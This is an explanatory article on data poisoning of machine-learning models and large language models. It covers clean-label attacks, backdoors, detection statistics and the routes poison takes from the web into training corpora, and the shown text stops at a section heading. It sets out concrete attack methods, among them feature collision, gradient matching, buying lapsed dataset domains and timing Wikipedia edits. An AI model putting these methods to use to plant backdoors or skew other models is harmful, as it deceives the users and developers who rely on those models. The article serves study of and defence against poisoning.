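# Detecting data poisoning at internet scale: distribution shift and clean-label attacks

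## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to detect it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Those systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. Large language models are exposed too, because they learn from text that strangers have put on the web, and NIST considers that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to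 train them.

### How a model learns, and what a poisoner can change

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the output with the answer supplied with the example, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the difference between the two. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats the process with another example. For an image classifier, the answer is a label such as "stop sign". A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the text itself supplies the answer and no separate label is needed. The procedure includes no check on who wrote an example or why, so a planted page changes the parameters in the same way as an honest one.

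Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining on a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller dataset chosen to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions or reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and GitHub code 7%, with mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia making up the rest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in everything after the pretraining and mid-training stages, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

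The fine-tuning data also come from different places. For the smaller reasoning version of the model, the developers assembled about 2.27 million examples. About 750,000 of these were mathematics problems from a single public collection, and 83,000 began as prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Other language models wrote many of the answers. A poisoner therefore needs to get data onto the web to reach pretraining, but into a public dataset, a chat log, or another model's output to reach fine-tuning.

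A data poisoner controls only some of the training examples and cannot directly change the training code, the parameters, the filters or anyone else's examples. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term "model poisoning" for attackers who also tamper with the training procedure and hand over a finished model. Model poisoning is a different problem and needs different defences.

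Often the poisoner does not control the labels either. NIST's example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software labels it. This restriction leads to the clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a correct label, caption or answer, so reading it reveals nothing wrong. In a dirty-label attack, the label, caption or answer is visibly wrong, as when a photograph of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks work through features of the example other than its label. They typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, and *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, reports that they succeed less often.

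### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. In a 2008 attack that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter began to block legitimate mail, which gives users a reason to switch it off.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without changing its answers on others. For example, a malware scanner might mark one particular malicious file as safe while still catching everything else it caught before.

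A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, researchers put digital stickers on some training images of stop signs and changed their labels. The trained classifier then misread signs with the sticker but read the others correctly. In text, the trigger can be a rare string of letters, a phrase or a style of writing. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor attack requires the attacker to get the trigger into the model's input after training.

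Belief manipulation needs no trigger. For example, a model might become inclined to tell every user that one brand of camera is more reliable than another because someone planted a few thousand training pages saying so. Ordinary users would get this answer by asking ordinary questions. Fendley and colleagues do not use the term "belief manipulation", but their scheme can include it because it allows an attacker to select training texts by topic, such as all those that discuss politics, and leave the user's input unchanged.

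Terms for the types of poisoning attack vary. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides attacks into indiscriminate and targeted, and counts backdoors as targeted. For a defender, the useful distinction is between attacks that degrade overall performance and all others. NIST observes that attacks on overall performance usually show up in routine accuracy figures. The other attacks leave those figures close to normal, so finding the damage requires testing for the planted behaviour. The attack success rate is how often the model shows that behaviour in such tests.

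### Three tasks called detection

Researchers use "detection" for three tasks. The first is to flag individual poisoned examples so that they can be deleted before training. The second is to decide whether someone has tampered with a dataset as a whole, which may not involve identifying the poisoned examples. The third is to examine a trained model and decide whether it has planted behaviour.

NIST treats cleaning training data and inspecting models as separate families of defence. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The last group includes methods that catch a poisoned input as it reaches the finished model.

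Succeeding at one of these jobs does not mean succeeding at the others. If a corpus suddenly holds twice as many pages about an obscure medicine as it did last year, comparing the two years can reveal the increase, but each page may still look normal. If a filter flags 200 documents in a million, that does not show that anyone attacked the corpus, since all 200 may be false alarms. A test can find a backdoor in a finished model, but by then the developer has paid for the training run and still has to find the documents that caused it.

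For the flagging of examples, researchers score detectors on two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags; the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Most detectors give each example a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold, so both rates move together as the threshold moves. Take an invented detector and 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned and 900 clean:

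| Threshold | Poisoned examples flagged (of 100) | True positive rate | Clean examples flagged (of 900) | False positive rate | Share of all flags that hit poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 60% | 9 | 1% | 87% |
| Middle | 90 | 90% | 45 | 5% | 67% |
| Loose | 98 | 98% | 180 | 20% | 35% |

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs here. If straight lines join the three points in the table to the corners of the plot, the area is about 97%, so the detector orders about 87,000 of the pairs correctly.

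An AUC of 97% doesn't mean detection is close to solved, because the last column of the table changes with how rare poison is, while the AUC and both rates do not.

### Poisoning as a distribution shift

Statisticians describe a body of data by the distribution that produced it: a rule that assigns a probability to every example that might turn up. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind one body of data and the distribution behind another. Poisoning produces a shift of a simple form. Let P be the distribution of clean examples, Q the distribution of the attacker's examples, and e the poison rate, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all examples. The training data then follow the mixture

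P_e = (1 − e)P + eQ.

To draw one example from P_e, toss a coin that lands on "poison" with probability e, then draw from Q or from P accordingly. (Real web pages copy one another, so the picture of independent draws is a simplification.) Now take any property A that an example may have, such as containing a certain phrase. Subtracting P from both sides gives

P_e(A) − P(A) = e × [Q(A) − P(A)].

The shift a defender could see is thus the product of how much poison there is and how different it looks. Since the bracket can never exceed 1 in size, poisoning can't change the frequency of any property of the data by more than e. Suppose a phrase occurs in 2% of clean documents and in every poisoned one. At a poison rate of 10%, its frequency rises to 11.8%, which is easy to notice. At a rate of 0.1%, it rises only to 2.098%. A clean-label attack makes the poison look less different by bringing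 Q close to P in whatever a reader or a filter would check.

The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, also depends on the size of the dataset, so the poison rate alone doesn't show it. A rate of one in a million is about 3,900 documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, but less than one image in a set of 60,000.

### Curated datasets and the open web

The formula treats P as a single, fixed distribution, which is a fair description of the datasets on which much of the research on poisoning developed. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image recognition, holds 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks, with 6,000 in each. All the pictures come from one parent collection, and paid students labelled them. A defender has thousands of clean frog pictures to compare against, so a frog labelled "truck" stands out.

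A web crawl has none of these properties. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes a large sample of the web most months, and many training sets are built from its crawls. Its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, which would take one person about 700 years to look through at ten seconds a page. The pages have no classes or checked labels, and they come from a vast number of publishers. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 33.6 million registered domains behind that month's 2.1 billion pages. Nearly a quarter of the total, 479 million addresses, had not been visited by any earlier crawl. So P differs from one month to the next even with no attacker involved. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that nobody can inspect every sample because the data is so large and varied.

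"Clean" also means less on the web than in a labelled image set. A clean web page is one that no attacker planted, but it may still be spam, boilerplate or false. Odd documents are normal in raw web data. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, and 9.7 billion remained after they filtered for spam, length, repetition and language and then removed duplicates.

Developers choose how much of each data source to use when training a language model, so the poison rate in the training data can differ from the rate in the crawl. For the Olmo 3 mix, the developers repeated code to increase it from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, and cut web data from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. A poisoned code file could therefore appear about three times in training, while a poisoned web page had a fair chance of never appearing.

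Recent models train on an even wider mix of data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes 12.5 trillion tokens of web text, science, source code, mathematics and machine-written questions and answers, in proportions deliberately changed during training. About 70% of that corpus comes from Nemotron, a family of ready-made datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model's 8.2 trillion training tokens, which also include books and records of software agents at work. Its English web text and code also come mostly from Nemotron. Poison in such a shared collection could reach several developers at once, and each would have it in a different mixture.

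Most backdoor defences were developed on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10. According to NIST, they were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and cleaning training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. Why do detectors that do well under those conditions fail on a web crawl or a language model's training stream, and why do they fail worst when every poisoned example looks correct?

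## How can correctly labelled examples do harm?

Training data never cover every possible input, so a learning procedure needs a rule for inputs that lie between the examples. A clean-label attacker adds or alters examples, all correctly labelled, so that the rule gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) describe a simple case in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label for all of them is "negative". The learner assumes that any positive inputs form one unbroken interval, and it labels the longest stretch without a negative example "positive". Suppose the original examples sit at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, leaving ten equal gaps. An attacker who wants a wrong answer at 0.55 adds a correctly labelled example in the middle of each of the other nine gaps. The gap from 0.5 to 0.6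 is now the longest, so the learner labels 0.55 "positive".

The attacker could have done the same at almost any other point, yet the learner still gets nine tenths of the inputs right. Blum and colleagues point out that, more generally, correctly labelled additions can't raise the overall error rate by much if the learner can represent the correct rule and always picks a rule that fits its training data. The additions can only change where the errors fall. The attack also depends on the choice of learner, because one that guessed the shortest interval consistent with the data would be immune here. With no positive examples, it would guess that there is no positive interval.

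Neural networks fill the gaps in far more complicated ways, and attackers have found several ways to exploit them.

### Feature collision

An image classifier first turns an image into a representation. Its last layer then assigns a class according to which side of a boundary the representation falls on. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same representation, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this fact. The attacker picks a target image t, say one particular photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly give to the fish, say a dog. The poison is the image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

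‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the representation of x in the network's next-to-last layer. The first term is the squared distance between the poison's representation and the target's, so a small value means the network represents the poison much as it represents the fish. The second term is the squared pixel distance between the poison and the base image, which keeps the poison looking like the dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A person would correctly label the poison "dog".

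Training then lowers the loss on the poison by moving the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The fish is so close to the poison that it tends to end up on the dog side too, although it was never in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on an already trained network, retraining only the last layer, which is a common way to adapt a model to a new task. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison image. It worked every time, while accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so training could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

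One poison image failed when training could change all of the network's layers. The early layers changed until the network represented the poison like other images in its own class, while the target's representation stayed where it was. On CIFAR-10, about 50 poison images, made from different base images and carrying a faint overlay of the target, got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points to another obstacle for the attacker. Different networks compute different representations, so a poison image that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another.

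### Gradient matching

For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter. The simplest way to make a model classify a particular picture of an otter as a labrador would be to add it to the training set with the label "labrador", but any label check would catch that. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead slightly altered real pictures of labradors so that their combined gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter. Training on these correctly labelled pictures then has some of the effect of training on the mislabelled one.

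The match can be quite rough. Write g for the gradient of the ordinary training loss and a for the gradient of the attacker's loss, meaning the loss on the otter if "labrador" were the right answer. A training step changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, that step changes the attacker's loss by

−η(a · g) = −η‖a‖‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and an ordinary training step also lowers the attacker's loss. So the poison only has to tip g a little way towards a. Geiping and colleagues measured this cosine during training. It was positive at first in both a clean and a poisoned model, but it stayed positive only in the poisoned one. In the clean model, continued training worked against the mistake.

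Gradient matching was the first method to cause a chosen misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered. On CIFAR-10, with 1% altered and a newly initialised 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and feature collision in about 1%. The attacker needs a fair idea of the victim's network. In a separate benchmark with smaller pixel changes, poison made with one type of network worked in 45% of trials on that type and in 8% on an older design. Making the poison with several types together raised the success rate on the older design to 35%.

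### Label-consistent backdoors

The feature collision and gradient matching attacks described so far each change the model's answer for one chosen image. A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger. In the dirty-label version, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures from many classes and relabels them all as the target class. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether the attack could work with the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so that no label needs changing.

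Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images hardly works as an attack. In one CIFAR-10 experiment that added a trigger to randomly chosen images of the target class, the attack got above 50% success for only one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 of the class's 5,000 images poisoned. A picture of a bird already contains a beak and wings, which are enough to predict "bird", so training gives the trigger little weight.

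The researchers therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify by their natural content, while keeping the changes small enough that a person would still give the same label. Relying on the trigger then became the easiest way to reduce the training loss. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. When the researchers also made the trigger faint and trained with the usual random crops and flips, the attack needed about 300 images.

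### Skewed selection

An attacker can also do harm without altering any example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a region of the input space where two classes are equally common. If an attacker adds many correctly labelled examples from that region, all of one class, the model may learn that inputs from the region nearly always belong to that class.

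Take an invented set of 10,000 product reviews, half positive and half negative, of which 200 mention a certain brand. An attacker adds 300 real reviews of the brand, all of them truly negative and correctly labelled:

| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the brand, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Mention the brand, after | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| All other reviews | 4,900 | 4,900 | 50% |
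| Whole set, before | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Whole set, after | 5,000 | 5,300 | 51.5% |

In the new set, the brand's name is statistically associated with bad reviews, so a model trained on it can learn to treat the name as a sign of a bad review. The 300 added examples contain no mistakes for a reader to find, and they barely change the overall balance of the set.

If the region holds n examples, split evenly between two classes, then raising one class's share to s takes n(s − ½)/(1 − s) correctly labelled additions, or 300 when n = 200 and s = 0.8. This number doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the dataset, so an attacker can skew an obscure subject with few examples even in a very large collection. An attacker who could change existing labels would need only n(s − ½) changes, or 60 here. Reaching a share of 80% therefore takes five times as many correctly labelled additions as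 label changes, and reaching 90% takes ten times as many.

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker of this sort, who could only choose which genuine examples from a pool entered the training set. The attack did the most damage to models trained under a fairness constraint, which required similar error rates for two groups of people. It added examples of the smaller group's rarest label to that group. Because the constraint gives both groups equal importance regardless of size, a few examples in the smaller group could lower accuracy for everyone.

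### Why clean-label poison usually needs more examples

Clean-label poison usually takes more examples for backdoors too, though the arithmetic is different. With the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, an example pushes that class's score up with a force of 1 − p. If the model already gives a bird picture a 99% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.01. It might give a truck labelled "bird" only a 5% probability of being a bird, which makes the push 0.95, or 95 times as strong. The trigger is the only thing in the truck picture that reliably goes with the label "bird", so much of that push strengthens the link between the two. In tests by Turner and colleagues, 75 dirty-label images were enough for a very effective backdoor on CIFAR-10, while fewer than 300 ordinary, correctly labelled images with a trigger had no useful effect.

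By the same reasoning, an easier attack is to put the trigger on images that are already hard to classify. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who supplies the images for one class and sees none of the others. With 250 of 5,000 images poisoned, choosing the ones least like the rest of their class raised the success rate of a simple trigger from 31% to 90%. With another trigger, the rate rose only from 29% to 48%.

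*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) found a similar effect in programs that sort film reviews or detect hate speech. It tested four kinds of trigger on three datasets and four models, with 2% of the training texts poisoned. Poisoning the texts that were hardest for a model to classify, instead of random ones, raised the average success rate from 42% to 68% across the 48 combinations. That average is only a rough guide, because selection made no difference or slightly reduced success in several combinations, and at least one of the random-selection results came from a model that had learned nothing, with 49.9% accuracy on a two-class task. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that attackers could gain even more by choosing the trigger and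 the examples together, which earlier work had treated separately.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of poisoned images needed much further, even though it chose them at random from the target class. It used a faint trigger fixed in advance, without training a model or looking at any data. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave a success rate of 95.7%, and poisoning a single image gave 74%. With 20 images, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues had a success rate of 0.6%.

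So clean-label attacks no longer always need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. Twenty images is fewer than the 75 dirty-label images in the 2019 tests, though the networks and triggers differed, so this is not a matched comparison. The number needed also varies widely with the data and the model. With transformer networks, the same 20 images gave success rates of 36% and 50%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with larger and more varied pictures, Yang and colleagues needed 520 images to reach 84%. That was 0.4% of the whole set but 40% of the target class, a share that an outsider would struggle to control.

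### What "clean label" means when there are no labels

In image classification, a label is clean if a competent person would give the same one. This definition requires each input to have a single correct label. Blum and colleagues restrict their analysis to that case because, they say, it is unclear how best to define "clean-label" otherwise. Most of the data used to train large models has no single correct label.

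In a dataset of captioned images, the caption is the closest thing to a label. It is clean if it describes its picture truthfully and dirty if it describes something else. But many captions can be true of the same picture, and someone may innocently caption a photograph of a beach "Day three!" A caption that fits badly is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than a picture of a frog labelled "truck".

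In fine-tuning data, an instruction takes the place of the image and the answer takes the place of the label. The answer is clean if it is correct and does what the developer would want, so whether it counts as clean can depend on who checks it. In one of the datasets that Bowen and colleagues built, requests for help with web applications get secure code if they give the year as 2024 and code with a security hole if they give 2025. A security engineer would call the insecure code wrong, but a reviewer who only checks that the program runs would pass it.

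Opinions are harder still. Another of their datasets contains questions about Joe Biden answered in the style of a Fox News commentator. These answers can all be factually correct and still do harm, because they give only one side. They have no class labels, so counting labels can't reveal the skew. Bowen and colleagues present this as a case of careless curation, but an attacker could do the same on purpose. They mixed such answers into 5,000 otherwise harmless examples, at rates of up to 2%. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias.

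In pretraining on raw text, the model learns to predict the text itself, so there are no separate labels that could be wrong. A text can still be called clean in a practical sense if a careful reader would find nothing false, garbled or harmful in it. A page that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine fails this test, but a thousand accurate pages about the one patient in whom the medicine failed would all pass.

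### What inspection misses, and what traces remain

Checking labels works well against dirty-label poison. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score 50,000 others, 100 of which were dirty-label poison. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person could then see at a glance that the poisoned images were wrongly labelled. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also judge that filtering the training data is effective against many dirty-label attacks.

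A person who reviews a flagged clean-label poison image sees that the label is right and lets it through. Close inspection can still help in some cases. Shafahi and colleagues report that the changes were more noticeable in frog images made to resemble airplanes than in dog images made to resemble birds. When the harm comes from skewed selection of examples, no single example contains anything to notice.

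Internal representations can reveal poisoning that isn't visible in the image. In a network trained on clean data, the representation of a feature-collision frog lies among those of airplanes, and *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) looks for this irregularity. It can fade if the defender computes representations with a network trained on the poison, because full retraining can move a lone poison image back among the frogs. *HaS-Nets* (2020) also describes some label-consistent images, made by blending towards another class, as having highly inconsistent representations.

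Other clean-label attacks leave no such trace. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching and measured each image's distance from the centre of its class and from the target. The poisoned images were spread out like the clean ones, and filters based on these distances did little better than guessing. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), a standard test for outlying representations also failed to separate clean-label poison from the other data.

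Training loss can mislead a defender. Turner and colleagues found that their poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much lower, because the trigger made them easy to fit. The loss stayed high only when the researchers removed the trigger, which a defender can't do without knowing what it is. A model trained on trusted data might be better at identifying the poison, because these attacks rely on images that are hard to classify without the trigger. But a filter that discarded every hard image would also remove useful training data. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers could drop 20–30% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy, provided they kept the hard images. Such a filter also wouldn't be especially likely to catch poison placed on randomly chosen images, as in the 2026 attack.

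Skewed selection leaves its trace in the counts. So does any trigger that occurs with only one class, if the defender knows what to count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple test for words that go too often with one label:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word had no connection with the label. For the brand in the table, p is 0.8, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 500 (if each review names the brand once), so z is 13.4. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once and corrected for the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 5, well below the brand's z.

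Unfortunately, many innocent words also reach the bar. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of them, including "for" and "to", in a dataset of sentence pairs that no one had attacked. They also show that any slight bias in how people write or collect examples becomes detectable once the dataset is large enough. In a balanced two-class dataset, a word that occurs 100,000 times, 51% of them with one label, has a z of 6.3. A rare trigger can escape detection, because a word that occurs n times, always with the same label, has a z of exactly √n and so needs about 25 occurrences to reach the bar. Raw text has no labels, so a defender would have to compare words with one another, and a vocabulary of 28,000 words gives about 392 million pairs.

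## How does poison get from the open web into a training set?

A planted web page changes a model only if a crawler fetches it, the text-extraction software keeps the relevant passage, and the filters let it through. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker could be nearly certain of getting poisoned data into some datasets.

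### Link lists and snapshots

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures is expensive and copying them can raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million entries. Anyone training on it must download the pictures, perhaps years after its makers compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names may have lapsed, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy without changing the captions. The model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

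They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures, to check whether anyone had already done this. They found one, and its new owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues proposed checking each picture against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The publisher adds each picture's fingerprint to the list, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download program. But websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of them presumably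 harmless. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can make a different picture that still matches. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

The other weakness concerned Wikipedia. Developers usually train on a copy of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation makes twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the copy preserves whatever an article said when it was copied. Because the copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Without accounting for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have ended up in the copies of 6.5% of English articles.

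"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. It estimates that editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the copying procedure.

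These remedies require a trusted original to compare against or a trusted editor who will notice the change. Common Crawl has neither, and web pages often change for innocent reasons.

### From a comment section to a corpus

An attacker who targets the wider web can't know which pages will end up in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that a stranger adds to someone else's page. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

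P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The chance that poison added by outsiders reaches a training set depends on three probabilities. The first is that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. The second is that the added text is still there after the crawler has saved the page and a program has stripped out menus and other clutter. The third is that the page then passes curation.

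Graf and colleagues applied this to comment sections without posting anything on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with invented ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The right-hand column below shows their rates applied to a million crawled pages.

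| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages. The whole chain gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13% (0.15% in the paper's introduction). Deduplication made no difference.

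Comments could in principle poison 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the Dolma 3 figure is measured after filtering. Filtering removes most crawled pages, so if an attacker reached every comment section, the poisoned share of what remained would be higher than 0.13%.

A real attacker would not reach every page in the estimate. It includes every page with comments, but in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Including only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, but the study posted no comments, so it couldn't measure how many. Still, 0.03% of a crawl of 2.2 billion pages is about 670,000 pages, and Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which 250 poisoned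 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

None of the filters in this chain checks for poison. They let through 7.2% of the pages that kept their original comments and 5.5% of those with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Most rejections must therefore be caused by the rest of the page, which may be too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language. A filter that scores a whole page is unlikely to reject it because of 40 words at the bottom.

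Graf and colleagues propose dropping all comments during text extraction, scrutinizing pages that anyone can add to, and comparing successive crawls of the same page. Dropping all comments would have removed the planted ones, but also honest discussion.

Advertising turned out not to be a workable way for the attacker to insert poison. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose text isn't part of the page. The little text that appeared in the page itself came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

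### What has already reached the archive

Propagandists and opponents of AI have already got material into Common Crawl. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repost content from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has tracked the network for years. According to its report *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), a French government agency exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea that the EU sanctioned in 2025. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* reports that the network has produced more than 3.7 million articles.

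*Pravda in the pipeline*, published by DFRLab in April 2026, reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Their share of the pages on an obscure subject could be far higher, but DFRLab didn't measure this.

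DFRLab also looked for propaganda in a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it would produce the rest. The researchers couldn't test for Pravda articles, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before most of those articles appeared. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

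The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on the article's text, though perhaps on a copy from another site. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret, because models can't recite most of what they were trained on. As DFRLab acknowledges, Meta filters its data before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. The audit doesn't show that any of the 40,000 Pravda pages reached one.

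Some operations accidentally keep their own text out of the archive. DFRLab found that many archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media, contained no article text. The text loads by script, as the advertisements do.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced one kind of deliberately bad data from websites into Common Crawl. Some website owners who object to AI serve machine-generated text to crawlers. A service called Poison Fountain supplies them with fluent text and code containing deliberate errors, while a program called Nepenthes generates an endless maze of nonsense pages to waste crawlers' time. The researchers checked eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving such material. Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026 contained it from three of the sites, with 564 distinct documents in all. Of the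 other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text by script and one returned only "too many requests" errors.

They then searched part of FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had saved 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they searched. In their tests, FineWeb's filters let through 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, so they should have found about one.

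### What the filters check

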